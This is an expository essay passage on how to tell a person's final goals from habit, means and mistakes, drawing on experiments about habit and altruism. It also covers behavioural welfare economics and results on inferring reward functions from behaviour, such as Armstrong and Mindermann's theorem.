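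In a 1981 experiment, Christopher Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then fed some of the rats pellets away from the lever and made those rats ill afterwards, so that they came to dislike the pellets. When returned to the lever, these rats pressed less. No pellets came out during this test, so the rats could not have learned then that pressing brought something they disliked. They must have already known that pressing produced pellets, and no longer wanted the pellets.

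After long training, though, rats sometimes keep pressing. In one such experiment, reported in *Stimulus control of habits*, one group of rats received lithium chloride, which makes them ill, and a comparison group received ordinary salt. The first group largely stopped eating the pellets. Yet when no pellets came out, both groups pressed about equally often. Once pressing brought pellets again, the rats that disliked them pressed less than the others.

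Persistence does not prove that a goal is final, because it can also come from habit. Psychologists say that these rats pressed the lever out of habit, which means that the sight of the lever or some other cue triggers the response, whatever the animal currently thinks of the result. Bennett's rule for attributing goals helps to separate habits from final goals. A rat with a habit presses when it meets the usual cue, while a rat that wanted to press levers should also climb over a barrier or learn a new trick to reach one. Likewise, if the overtime worker goes on ticking the same boxes on the rota after the concerts stop, she may be acting from habit. Habit is a poor explanation if she also moves her savings to a better account and applies for a job with higher pay.

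In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues taught participants to press keys for two snacks, each signalled by a different abstract image. One group trained for one day and the other for three. The participants then ate one of the snacks until they were sick of it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing, which suggests that practice had turned the action into a habit.

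Later researchers could not repeat this result. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failures to induce habits in people by extra training. Two further teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also found that people behaved much the same after one day of training as after three. But when the teams sorted their participants into groups, most people in both conditions had hardly changed their behaviour after eating their fill. The teams concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that one day is enough.

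Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected a simpler explanation, that many participants still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it on the spot and could save it for later. Some may also have pressed out of boredom or because they thought they were supposed to get a high score.

So the researchers replaced the snacks with money. Students at the University of Málaga pressed keys to collect diamonds and gold bars, both of which increased their final payment. After training, a message announced a crisis and said that gold would now reduce their money. Of the 107 students in the analysis, 55 had completed two blocks of training in one day and 52 had completed twelve over three days.

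Both groups cut back sharply on pressing for gold, and extra training did not make them cut back less. Of the students, 71 changed their behaviour a great deal and 36 changed it only a little. Those who changed little made up 12 of the 52 students who trained for three days and 24 of the 55 who trained for one day, the opposite of what we would expect if practice created habits in this task. They also tended to rate gold as less unpleasant after the announcement, which suggests that some of them had misunderstood it.

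Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then reanalysed the data from the two earlier teams. In both sets, people whose liking for the snack had fallen less also tended to change their behaviour less. The correlations were modest, at about 0.20 and 0.28, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. The finding makes it much less convincing that everyone who persisted did so out of habit, though it doesn't show that all of them still wanted the snack.

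Molinero and colleagues found that the other version of the test, which reverses the link, also fails to detect habits in people. Other methods have revealed human habits. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports that extra training did produce more habitual errors in a maze task, and other researchers have found habits by forcing people to respond quickly. People who have time to think can probably override a habit that would otherwise show.

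The snack experiments suggest that anyone trying to work out another person's final goals needs to break the link between means and end properly. Telling someone that the concerts are over may not convince her. She may be hoping for a new promoter, or saving in case she moves to another city. If she keeps working, we should find out what she believes about the future before we decide that she loves money.

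### Why people help

The most thorough attempts to separate means from ends concern the much older dispute between egoists and altruists. Egoists, such as Thomas Hobbes, hold that all our final goals are self-interested, so we help others only as a means to benefit ourselves. Altruists hold that another person's well-being is sometimes a final goal. Both sides agree that people often make sacrifices to help each other, so examples of kindness don't show which side is right.

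The American psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades testing the idea that empathy leads to altruism. By empathy he meant feelings such as sympathy and compassion for someone in need. He and others had good evidence that people who feel empathy are more likely to help. But an egoist can accept this. Perhaps empathy is unpleasant, and people help because they want the feeling to stop.

In-Mind's *Altruism*, by researchers who took part in this work, explains how they tried to separate altruistic from egoistic explanations of helping. They varied whether helping was the best way to relieve the other person's need, or the best way to get what egoists say the helper really wants. If someone only wants to stop feeling bad, walking away should work as well as helping when leaving is easy. Someone who wants the other person's suffering to end can achieve that only by helping.

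In an experiment that Batson and his colleagues published in 1981, students watched what they thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. It was actually a recording of an actress. After two trials, Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the student watching whether she would take Elaine's place. If they refused, some students could leave at once, while others would have to watch eight more trials. To vary empathy, the experimenters gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with values and interests either very similar to the student's own or very different.

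Among students who felt little empathy for Elaine, 64 per cent agreed to take the shocks when refusing meant watching more of them, but only 18 per cent agreed when they could leave. Among students who felt a lot of empathy, the figures were 82 per cent and 91 per cent. Being able to leave therefore made students with little empathy much less likely to help, but had no clear effect on the others. Batson had predicted this pattern on the hypothesis that empathy creates a final goal of helping. Each of the four groups had only eleven students, but the team found the same pattern in further experiments with other kinds of need and other ways of making it easy to leave.

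In one variation, the experimenters told the students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who felt a lot of empathy then tended to leave when they could. This is only weak evidence for egoism over altruism, because a stronger goal can outweigh a real final goal. Someone with a slight love of money, for example, may still give up extra pay for an evening of rest.

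Another egoist explanation is that people help to avoid disapproval, and that they expect more of it when the victim arouses empathy. To test this, Batson's team gave students notes from a lonely newcomer called Janet and invited them to spend time with her. Some students believed that nobody would know if they refused, while others believed that Janet and the experimenter would know. Students who had tried to imagine Janet's feelings offered more of their time in both cases, so fear of disapproval doesn't explain the effect of empathy.

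Another explanation is that leaving the room doesn't stop people thinking about the victim. Most of us would go on worrying about our mother if we left her in distress. If the students in the Elaine experiment expected to stay upset after leaving, then helping was their only way to feel better, and the egoist makes the same prediction as Batson. In 2009, Eric Stocks and his colleagues therefore varied how easily people expected to forget the victim. Empathy led people to help even when they expected to forget easily.

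A more radical suggestion is that people who feel empathy stop distinguishing between themselves and the person in need, so that in helping her they are really helping themselves. In 1997, Robert Cialdini and his colleagues asked participants to choose a pair of overlapping circles that represented their relationship with the person in need, and to say how far they would use the word "we" to describe it. In three studies, these measures of "oneness" seemed to explain helping better than empathy did. Batson's team criticised the methods and found in two experiments of their own that empathy did matter.

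The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether the circles measure the right thing. A woman of thirty who saves for her retirement is being prudent, not altruistic, because she is the same person who will benefit. For the egoist's argument to work, helpers would have to believe that they and the victim were one person in that sense, and anyone who really thought she existed in two bodies at once would be delusional. Choosing two overlapping circles shows only that helpers feel close or similar to the victim.

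At least one egoist explanation remains untested. Many people believe in a God who sees everything they do and punishes those who fail to help. Sealed envelopes and anonymous forms would not reassure them, so the experiment with Janet can't rule out that some participants helped because they feared divine punishment. Researchers could test this by comparing believers with atheists. If empathy had the same effect on both, the explanation would be much less plausible.

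Disproving egoism would not prove that altruism is true, either. People might help Elaine because they have a final goal of obeying a moral rule or following some other norm of their culture. Batson admitted that there was no clear evidence either way about moral principles. Some helping may also be a habit, like a well-trained rat's pressing, with no final goal behind it on that occasion. A later study of 680 people online strongly supported the link between empathy and helping, but it did not settle why empathy has that effect.

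Still, the dispute has made progress. Each time egoists named a benefit that they thought helpers wanted, psychologists could work out how people would behave if they wanted only that, and several of these predictions turned out to be false. An egoist can always say that helpers want some selfish benefit or other, but this predicts nothing until the egoist says which one. An egoist who keeps adding new benefits is much like the interpreter who invents a false belief to explain each thing the mud-lover does. So the experiments are some evidence against premise 3, because readings that differed over final goals usually turned out to predict different behaviour.

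### The miser

The link-breaking test assumes that a person's wants stay the same while we change her beliefs. But people's wants do change, and the test itself may sometimes change them.

Suppose a clerk has saved for twenty years to buy a particular cottage by the sea, and then the cliff collapses and takes the cottage with it. He doesn't look for another one. He goes on saving, a little harder than before, and enjoys reading his bank statements. He may have loved money for its own sake all along, or he may have wanted it only for the cottage and come to love it when he had nothing else to save for. Mill observed that people often come to love money in some such way. The clerk would keep saving in either case, so the test doesn't show whether he loved money for its own sake before the collapse.

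This test could also lead us to mistake an end for a means. If the overtime worker stops taking shifts when the concerts end, she may have loved money for its own sake until the disappointment put her off it.

A result from Armstrong and Mindermann makes this objection precise. Any policy fits the assumption that the person always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, if we give a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. A situation can include whether there are any concerts, so we can revise Reading B to give working a reward of 0.9 while there are concerts and 0 when there are none. The revised reading matches Reading A in both worlds, although under it she is still short-sighted and still values work for its own sake.

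This is why observing someone in more and more environments may not be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast it with a milder problem that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh had studied. If we know that a person always acts optimally, then watching her in enough different environments can remove the important uncertainty about her rewards. If we don't know how she plans, it may not. (Reversing her goals and her planning together raises a further difficulty, which has more to do with what counts as a mistake.)

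Repeated tests still help a good deal. Suppose the hall closes in March, reopens in April and closes again in June, and the worker stops taking shifts, starts again and stops again. Reading A predicts all of this from one unchanging love of music. If instead her love of work comes and goes, it must have changed three times, always in the right direction and on the day she heard the news. Some wants change that fast, as hunger does after a meal, but a love of money usually takes years to grow or fade.

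We can also separate what is true from what she believes. If she hears a false rumour that the hall has closed, Reading A predicts that she will stay at home, while the revised Reading B predicts that she will go to work, since there are still concerts. A defender could revise Reading B again, so that working is rewarding only while she *believes* it will get her to a concert. But a desire that comes and goes with that belief is very close to what we ordinarily call wanting something as a means. The defender can still say that she wants to work for its own sake whenever she has the belief. Lewis's version of charity would count against this, much as it counts against attributing to Karl a love of long life that depends on the day he was born.

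Repeated tests can rule out any rival interpretation in which the person's final goals stay fixed, and they make rivals with changing goals look more and more contrived. But they can't rule out an interpretation in which the goals change in exactly the way needed to fit every result. To rule that out, we have to assume that people's final goals are fairly stable, or at least that they don't change whenever it would be convenient for an interpreter. That assumption is reasonable for most people, but the tests don't establish it.

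When someone really is turning into a miser, tests at different times can show the change. In the model of the overtime worker, suppose that the reward for keeping money slowly rises from 0 while everything else stays the same. Without concerts, working is worth 0.9 times that reward, so she will start working during closures once the reward passes about 0.56. While the hall is open, she will go on buying tickets until the reward passes 1. Between those values, her ordinary life looks just as it did when she cared only for music, and only a closure would reveal the difference. Above 1, she keeps the money and skips the concerts even when the hall is open, so the change is visible without a closure.

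Testing what people want can change what they want. If the hall where a woman hears music closes every few months, she may learn that savings are more reliable than music, and so come to love money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions some evidence of a similar effect in children of about eighteen months. They will cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, even if nobody rewards them, but rewards seem to weaken their wish to help. An experimenter who used rewards to find out why children help might therefore change their reasons for helping.

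Batson's method avoids some of this by testing each person only once and comparing similar groups. If the experimenter chooses at random who can leave easily, the groups should start with much the same goals on average. An easy way out could still change what people want when they learn of it. The method also gives only an average, so we can't use it to work out one particular clerk's goals.

To settle the clerk's case, we would need to know what he would have done earlier. Suppose an aunt had offered him the cottage as a gift in his tenth year of saving. If he would have accepted it and stopped saving, he probably came to love money later. If he would have accepted it and kept saving just as hard, with nothing else to buy, he probably loved money already. Nobody made him the offer, so his neighbours may never find out. But an interpretationist who counts what people would have done can still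 say there was a right answer about whether he loved money by then.

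## Telling goals from mistakes

We can learn what the overtime worker wants by cancelling the concerts only if she acts fairly sensibly on her goals. When she stops taking shifts because the hall has closed, we conclude that she was working for the music. But if we allow for enough mistakes, she might instead love money and be bad at pursuing it, or dislike music and be even worse at avoiding it. These readings sound silly, but premise 2 of the argument for convention is that several readings of a person can tie for best. To reject that premise, we need something that makes the silly readings worse than the ordinary one.

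### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an observer who already knows a person's whole policy, and so would learn nothing more by watching. A planner and a reward function fit the person if the planner, given the reward function, produces exactly that policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. They prove this in one line by choosing the planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. Suppose someone claims that the worker's only final goal is to own umbrellas. The claim fits everything she does if her planning is so bad that any goal would lead her to take extra shifts and buy concert tickets. Similarly, for any planner that can produce the policy, some reward function will make it do so.

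Three of the pairs that fit any policy are so crude that Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. Reversing both halves of the ordinary reading gives another pair.

| Reading | How she plans | What she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | She follows her actual policy, whatever she wants. | Nothing. Every action has a reward of 0. |
| Greedy | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward. | Whatever she does. Each thing she does has a reward of 1, and everything else 0. |
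| Anti-greedy | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. | Anything but what she does. Each thing she does has a reward of −1, and everything else 0. |
| Reversed twin | She plans as she does on the ordinary reading, but aims for the worst result. | The opposite of what she wants on the ordinary reading. |

We can check the reversed twin against the worker's figures on Reading A. For her twin, resting has a reward of −0.5 and a concert −1, the discount is still 0.9, and she chooses the option with the lowest total. Working and then going to a concert comes to −0.9, resting comes to −0.5, and working and keeping the money comes to 0. So she works and goes to the concert. If the concerts stop, resting has the lowest total, so she rests.

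No other test would distinguish the twin from the ordinary worker either, because she does whatever the worker would do, including saying she loves music. On this reading, she hates music but fails when she tries to say so, just as she fails when she tries to stay away from concert halls.

One rule converts Reading A into Reading C, and another converts Reading A into its twin. Readings A and C rank the worker's possible evenings in the same order, but the twin reverses that order. The reversal would be only a difference in bookkeeping if "reward" were just a name for the numbers in a calculation. But if "reward" stands for what she wants, Reading A and its twin contradict each other about whether she wants music.

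The contradiction has practical consequences. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by Armstrong, compares such readings to a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use the angel theory and get every calculation right. But someone trying to give the worker what she wants would buy her tickets on one reading and keep her away from music on the other.

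### How much a wrong guess could cost

*Regret* measures how bad such a mistake would be. It is the highest possible total reward minus the total that a policy actually brings. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and his colleagues about a machine that has no information about which reward function is right. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the greatest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

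Reversing a reward function shows why. Under the reward function that puts the best and worst policies furthest apart, the machine's regret is its distance below the best policy. Under the reverse of that function, its regret is its original distance above the worst policy. These two distances add up to the whole gap between the best and worst policies, so one of them must be at least half of it.

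Suppose a machine has to arrange the worker's evening and can't tell her from her twin. The totals on Reading A range from 0, for working and keeping the money, to 0.9, for working and going to a concert. If the machine chooses the concert, its regret is 0 if she loves music and 0.9 if she is the twin. If it takes the safer option and lets her rest, its regret is 0.4 or 0.5, depending on which woman she is. None of the three evenings keeps the regret below 0.45, half the range, in both cases.

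The bound concerns the worst case, which may be very unlikely. If the machine were 99 per cent sure that the worker loves music, it should buy the ticket, since its expected regret would be only 0.009. But it would need grounds for that confidence, and by hypothesis her behaviour can't provide them.

### Why the simplest reading is no help

Scientists reject the angel theory because general relativity is simpler, and we might hope to reject the worker's twin in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a reading's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it in full, called its Kolmogorov complexity. This measure is close to Dennett's test for a real pattern, which also compares lengths of description.

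They argue first that any pair that fits the worker contains her policy, because we can recover the policy by running the planner on the reward function. So no pair can be much shorter than the policy. They then argue that a degenerate pair is only slightly longer than the policy. The greedy reading adds only the instructions to give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and then to pick the highest number. If the shortest pair takes a million bits and these instructions take at most 200, the greedy reading takes at most 1,000,200.

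Third, the ordinary reading is probably much longer, because it has to specify how far each of her decisions falls short of her goals. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full reading of the worker would include how strongly this bias and hundreds of others affect her. The degenerate readings need no such details. On the greedy reading, for instance, she never falls short of her goals. Armstrong and Mindermann present this step as a conjecture and support it with informal arguments.

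The case of the twin doesn't depend on the conjecture. We get her from the ordinary reading by changing two signs, and we can get back by changing them again, so neither reading can be much shorter than the other.

What counts as "much" depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the ordinary reading of the worker and every other reading takes billions of symbols. Simplicity would then favour the ordinary reading, but only because the inventor had already picked it, as in Dennett's trick of giving each frame a name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their theorems to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as changing a sign or finding the largest number in a list, add no more than a fixed number of bits to a pair. They rely on intuition for how small that number should be. A reviewer of an earlier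 version of their paper complained that the number might be large, which would make the result much less impressive. The worry is fair in principle, but changing a sign is a short instruction in any language people use.

A defender of simplicity could propose a language with short words for the ways people go wrong, such as "forgot", "panicked" and "gave in". Such a language would not be rigged to suit the worker, and it might make the ordinary reading shorter than the greedy one. But it would presumably also have a short word for "opposite", which would make the twin about as short as the original.

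If the best reading is just the one that is short and predicts well, the worker and her twin tie, and nothing makes it true that she wants to hear music.

### Whether the twin is a reading at all

An interpretationist can reply that prediction and brevity were never the only standards for a reading. Dennett and Lewis both also expect it to make the person broadly rational. The reversed twin fails completely at everything she tries to do. On this view, her reading is ruled out entirely, because an interpretation can't assign someone goals that she never acts on.

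This rules out the twin, but the greedy reading passes the same test perfectly. On that reading, the worker always gets exactly what she wants, so if she leaves her keys in the front door overnight, she wanted them there. Armstrong's post likewise argues that the simplest explanation of human behaviour is that people are always fully rational, and that this isn't the explanation we want. To rule out the greedy reading, an interpreter must be charitable about what people want as well as about how well they pursue it. She has to think it more reasonable to want a safe house and forget the keys than to want the keys in the door.

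Readings that reverse only one or two goals are harder to exclude, because they still make the person sensible in nearly every other respect. A reader's comment on Armstrong's post describes a person who drinks coffee every morning. He may want coffee, or he may prefer not to drink it but be unable to wake up without it, in which case a helpful machine should wean him off. The comment then applies the same reasoning to heroin. Someone who tried it would be happy and would act as if he wanted more, so a machine might infer that people want heroin and avoid it by mistake.

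Charity surely counts against the heroin reading. It is much less clear which reading of the coffee case is more charitable. The overtime worker may be a similar case. Suppose she buys tickets on impulse and feels guilty when she next checks her bank balance. She may want the concerts and feel guilty because she had thrifty parents, or she may want to save and buy the tickets out of weakness. She has an ordinary goal and an ordinary failing on either reading.

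We choose between such readings using what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply them, and Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to Hume's argument that we can't infer what ought to be from what is. People often agree about one another's mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions. An interpretationist would explain the agreement differently. If having goals partly consists in acting sensibly on them, then an interpreter who assumes that people do so isn't adding an assumption of her own.

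We can compare the two views by imagining an interpreter who drops the assumption and announces that everybody hates whatever they pursue. We would think she had stopped using "hate" in the usual sense, not that she had made a surprising discovery. So the general requirement that people mostly act on their goals seems to be part of the concept of a goal.

People differ in the detailed standards they use to tell goals from mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds when they heard an argument for one side. The order of survey questions can change what people say about their own values. All these people presumably understood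 the word "want". They may share a concept and disagree about how to apply it, as people do with "fair", but it is hard to believe that the concept settles every such dispute.

If this is right, premise 2 is false for reversed twins but may still be true for the coffee drinker. Ties of that kind would affect some of a person's goals but not most of them.

### The rational agent inside

Economists have had the same argument about how to measure welfare. They traditionally measured it by how well people's preferences were satisfied, and inferred those preferences from choices. This works badly when choices are inconsistent, so many economists now treat such choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this method treats a human being as a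 rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. They argue that economists use psychology to explain the shell's errors but take the inner agent's rationality for granted, with no psychological explanation of it.

One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. The experimenters asked some students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. They gave other students a mug first and asked whether they would sell it for the same sums. Both groups could go home with the same things. Yet the median value that students put on the mug was $3.12 when they were choosing and $7.12 when they were selling, probably because losing something feels worse than failing to gain it. Being handed a mug first is hardly a good reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

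Consistency doesn't help with the Allais paradox either. In the first of two choices, people can have $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, they can have an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 or a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the chance of the larger prize in the second. This combination violates expected utility theory, because the second choice is just the first with an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 removed from both options. But taking the first option both times would be consistent with the theory, and so would taking the second both times, so the theory gives no grounds for saying which of the two choices was the mistake.

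Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. In some energy markets, rival suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Hardly anyone would say that paying more is these customers' goal. Prices rank the tariffs independently of how the customer sees them, but nothing similar ranks a mug against $5, or an apple against a Mars bar.

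Thoma (2021) replies to Sugden in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* by asking what kind of thing the reconstructed preferences are meant to be. If they are actual mental states, then everyone who makes the usual choices in the Allais paradox is acting against her better judgement, which is psychologically unrealistic. If they are only the preferences she would have under ideal conditions, they may not be hers in the relevant sense. For example, someone who knew all publicly available information might have no wish to read, but it doesn't follow that an ignorant person has no interest in books now.

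Thoma defends a more cautious method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They set aside choices that are clearly mistakes, such as a vegetarian's refusal of a sweet mince pie that she wrongly thinks contains meat. They then count one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. On this method, if a customer's choice between chocolate and a banana depends on where the cafeteria puts them, it is indeterminate which is better for her. An interpretationist could similarly say that there is no fact about whether the coffee drinker wants his coffee, so the interpreter would have nothing to choose when there is a tie.

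Even this method requires someone to decide which mistakes are clear. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, argue that the various ways of inferring welfare from inconsistent choices all rest on values that economists endorse. They state four of these values as axioms so that readers can see what they are asked to accept. These values are what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

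### Putting a price on mistakes

The economist Glenn Harrison and the philosopher Don Ross think that economists can measure mistakes without assuming an inner agent. Their *Behavioral Welfare Economics and the Quantitative Intentional Stance* (2023) proposes a statistical version of Dennett's intentional stance. They regard preferences as something an observer attributes to a person from outside. In an earlier paper, *Varieties of paternalism and the heterogeneity of utility structures* (2017), they argued that the more precisely an economist specifies a preference, the less plausible it is that the person consciously represents it.

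*Models of Risk Preferences* (2023) describes the method in its introduction. The observer first estimates what the person prefers and how she perceives risks, using the best models the evidence allows. The observer then works out what she should choose in a new situation. If she chooses that, the observer counts her choice as a gain in welfare, and otherwise as a loss.

Gao, Harrison and Tchernis (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Risk Preferences*, applied this method to insurance, using data on 111 people. Each person had made 80 choices between lotteries and 24 choices about whether to insure against a loss. They used the lottery choices to estimate how the value of money to each person changed as she got more of it, and how pessimistic she was about probabilities. From these estimates they calculated the certain amount of money that would be worth as much to her as buying the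 insurance, and the amount that would be worth as much as not buying it. They took the difference between the two amounts as her gain or loss from each purchase.

Estimates of a person's taste for risk and of their pessimism can offset each other. For one participant, the older of two statistical methods indicated a strong taste for risk and extreme pessimism, while the newer one indicated a slight dislike of risk and mild pessimism. Both pairs of estimates implied that the participant would give up the same modest amount to avoid a gamble.

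A simplified form of the model, with invented figures, shows why the choice of description matters. On each reading, a woman values *x* dollars at *x* raised to some power and treats a probability *p* of the better outcome as *p* raised to another power.

| | Likes risk, very pessimistic | Slightly cautious, mildly pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Value of *x* dollars | *x*² | *x*^0.9 |
| Weight she gives to a probability *p* of the better outcome | *p*^2.32 | *p*^1.04 |
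| Certain sum worth as much to her as an even chance of $100 or nothing | about $45 | about $45 |
| Most that insurance is worth to her if she has $100 and a 10 per cent risk of losing $80 | about $11 | about $9 |

On the first reading, she treats an even chance as a chance of about 0.2, so the gamble is worth 0.2 × 100² = 2,000 to her, the same as roughly $45 for certain. The second reading gives almost the same answer. But if she buys the insurance for $10, she is about $1 better off on the first reading, while on the second she has made a mistake that costs her a little over $1.

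These readings predict different choices about insurance and other gambles, so with enough choices from a perfectly consistent person, we could tell which one was right. Real people are less consistent, and 80 choices may not be enough. The newer method therefore also uses information from the other participants, which pulls unusual estimates towards the group. Gao and colleagues could compare the methods for 80 people, and for nine of them the methods' estimated curves for the value of money bent in opposite directions. The newer method assumes that a person is probably much like other people, which is sensible, but the person's own choices don't establish it. This assumption resembles Lewis's suggestion that we interpret Karl by first interpreting his kind.

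Harrison and Ross also allow the observer's purposes to affect what counts as an error. People who give probabilities unusual weights violate expected utility theory, and the observer can treat this either as part of how they choose or as a mistake. Harrison and Ross normally use the model that describes people best, including these weights. But they allow that a policymaker with a good and explicit reason may evaluate everyone by expected utility theory, even if it describes them less well. After advising an investment bank, they had already concluded that economists need ethical judgement to decide which forms of paternalism are appropriate in a particular case.

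This is more candid than appealing to an inner agent, but it gives premise 4 only limited support. A policymaker who judges insurance purchases by expected utility theory has chosen a standard for evaluating them. It doesn't follow that the buyers now want something different, just as Ella's wishes don't change when her doctor decides to act on Brown's reading.

Grüne-Yanoff (2022), in *What preferences for behavioral welfare economics?*, accepts that how we should interpret preferences depends on our purpose. He argues that economists who want to separate preferences from errors need to know both how people are disposed to choose and what mental processes and representations produce their choices. If so, an interpreter's purpose may determine which facts matter without determining what those facts are. For the student who asks $7.12 for her mug, it would matter whether she had grown attached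 to it or had just never considered what else the money would buy. Finding out may require evidence about what goes on inside her, and an interpretationist would have to explain why such evidence bears on what she wants.

### Recovering goals under stated assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems apply when we assume nothing about the planner. Other researchers have looked for plausible assumptions that would let us recover a person's goals.

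Watching a person for longer does not always help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof of this for a program that knows a person only from a record of her past. Suppose the worker's record would be the same whether she would be better off with more shifts or with cheaper tickets. The program must then recommend shifts with the same probability in both cases. If it is right 70 per cent of the time when more shifts would be better, it is right at most 30 per cent of the time when cheaper tickets would be better. So in at least one of the two cases it is wrong at least half the time, however long the record is. The paper lists three remedies: reliable statements of preference, interventions, and justified restrictions on what might be true of the person.

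An intervention such as cancelling the concerts reveals more of the worker's policy, but it can't distinguish her from her reversed twin, who has the same policy. Her statements help only if we already assume she is reliable. So we need a restriction to rule out the twin.

The most common restriction is to assume that people are nearly rational and make only random slips, so they choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the twin, whose errors are systematic. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that behaviour still fixes the rewards only up to reward shaping, which was the difference between Readings A and C. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that rewards inferred in several environments can carry over to a new one without being fully identified, if the environments differ enough in what each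 action leads to. But people repeat their mistakes. If the worker forgets every month to cancel a magazine she never reads, a program that assumes random slips will infer that she likes the magazine.

We can also limit the size of the errors instead of describing them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) considers several people who perform a task imperfectly, and assumes a limit on how far each one falls short of the best possible result. It then keeps only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit. With a limit of 0.1, the worker's reversed reward function would be ruled out, because under it she falls short by 0.9. But a reward of zero for everything would pass, because every result would be equally good. The researchers therefore need other ways to deal with the remaining ambiguity.

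Other results depend on a specific model of how people go wrong:

- *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) assumes that a deliberate system and a second system jointly produce each choice, in the way its model describes. Choices between two options can't reveal the deliberate ranking, because the systems interact. Researchers can recover it by adding a third option and seeing how the odds between each pair change.
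- *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) deals with people who don't pay full attention to their options. One of its results assumes that the economist knows what the person expected beforehand, and that those expectations were partly correct.
- *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) estimates how much extra weight people give to the present. It assumes that some changes affect what a choice will bring later but not what it brings now.

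The assumption about present bias matters. Many psychologists think that people discount steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved that the behaviour of such people alone generally doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to identify the best policy for them. But suppose the hall announces that next month's tickets will be cheaper and changes nothing about tonight's. The worker's response shows how much weight she gives to next month. With at least two suitable comparisons, an economist can separate her ordinary impatience from her present bias.

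A program could also learn about mistakes from people whose goals we already know. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found this very difficult. Learning the biases helped a little, but the program did worse overall than one that used an exact but slightly wrong model of rationality. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) had more success with simulated robots. Its program trained on examples of behaviour labelled with the correct rewards. It could then infer from gestures that only reached towards the goal that a robot was meant to pick up an object and put it somewhere. A second robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82 for closeness to the goal, against 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Programs that imitated the gestures scored zero or less.

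The program could learn to infer goals even from agents who pursued them very badly, provided that different goals still led to different behaviour. It could even handle reversed twins, since it would learn from the labels that they pursue what they hate. But somebody has to write the labels. Engineers can do this for robots because they set the tasks. For people, the labels would record what someone already took them to want, so whoever wrote them would first have to settle cases like the coffee example.

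The models of choice depend less on such decisions, since we can test some of their assumptions. According to an older theory of choice, for example, adding a third option never changes the relative odds of choosing the first two, and an experiment can test this. But even a well-tested model may not settle which of its parts describes a mistake. Suppose two economists agree on how much extra weight the worker gives to the present when she decides whether to buy a ticket tonight. One may call this a bias that keeps her from saving, and the other may say that tonight's concert is what she wants most.

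## Whether looking inside settles the matter

Two economists could agree about everything the overtime worker will do, still disagree about whether she is biased towards the present or just wants tonight's concert most, and ask a neuroscientist to decide. Dennett and Davidson think an interpreter never has to examine anyone's brain. But premise 1 of the argument for convention is only that a person has a final goal if and only if the best reading assigns it, which leaves open what that reading has to fit. If two beings could behave alike in every situation and want different things, then either that premise is false or a good reading has to fit more than behaviour.

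### Things that only seem to want

In *Sense and Content* (1983), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no brain, controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer holds a vast but finite list of rules, each specifying how a typical human with a certain history would respond to a certain stimulus. The body therefore behaves exactly as a person would. It buys concert tickets, and it turns down extra shifts when the hall closes. Peacocke thought it had no beliefs or desires and was only a marionette.

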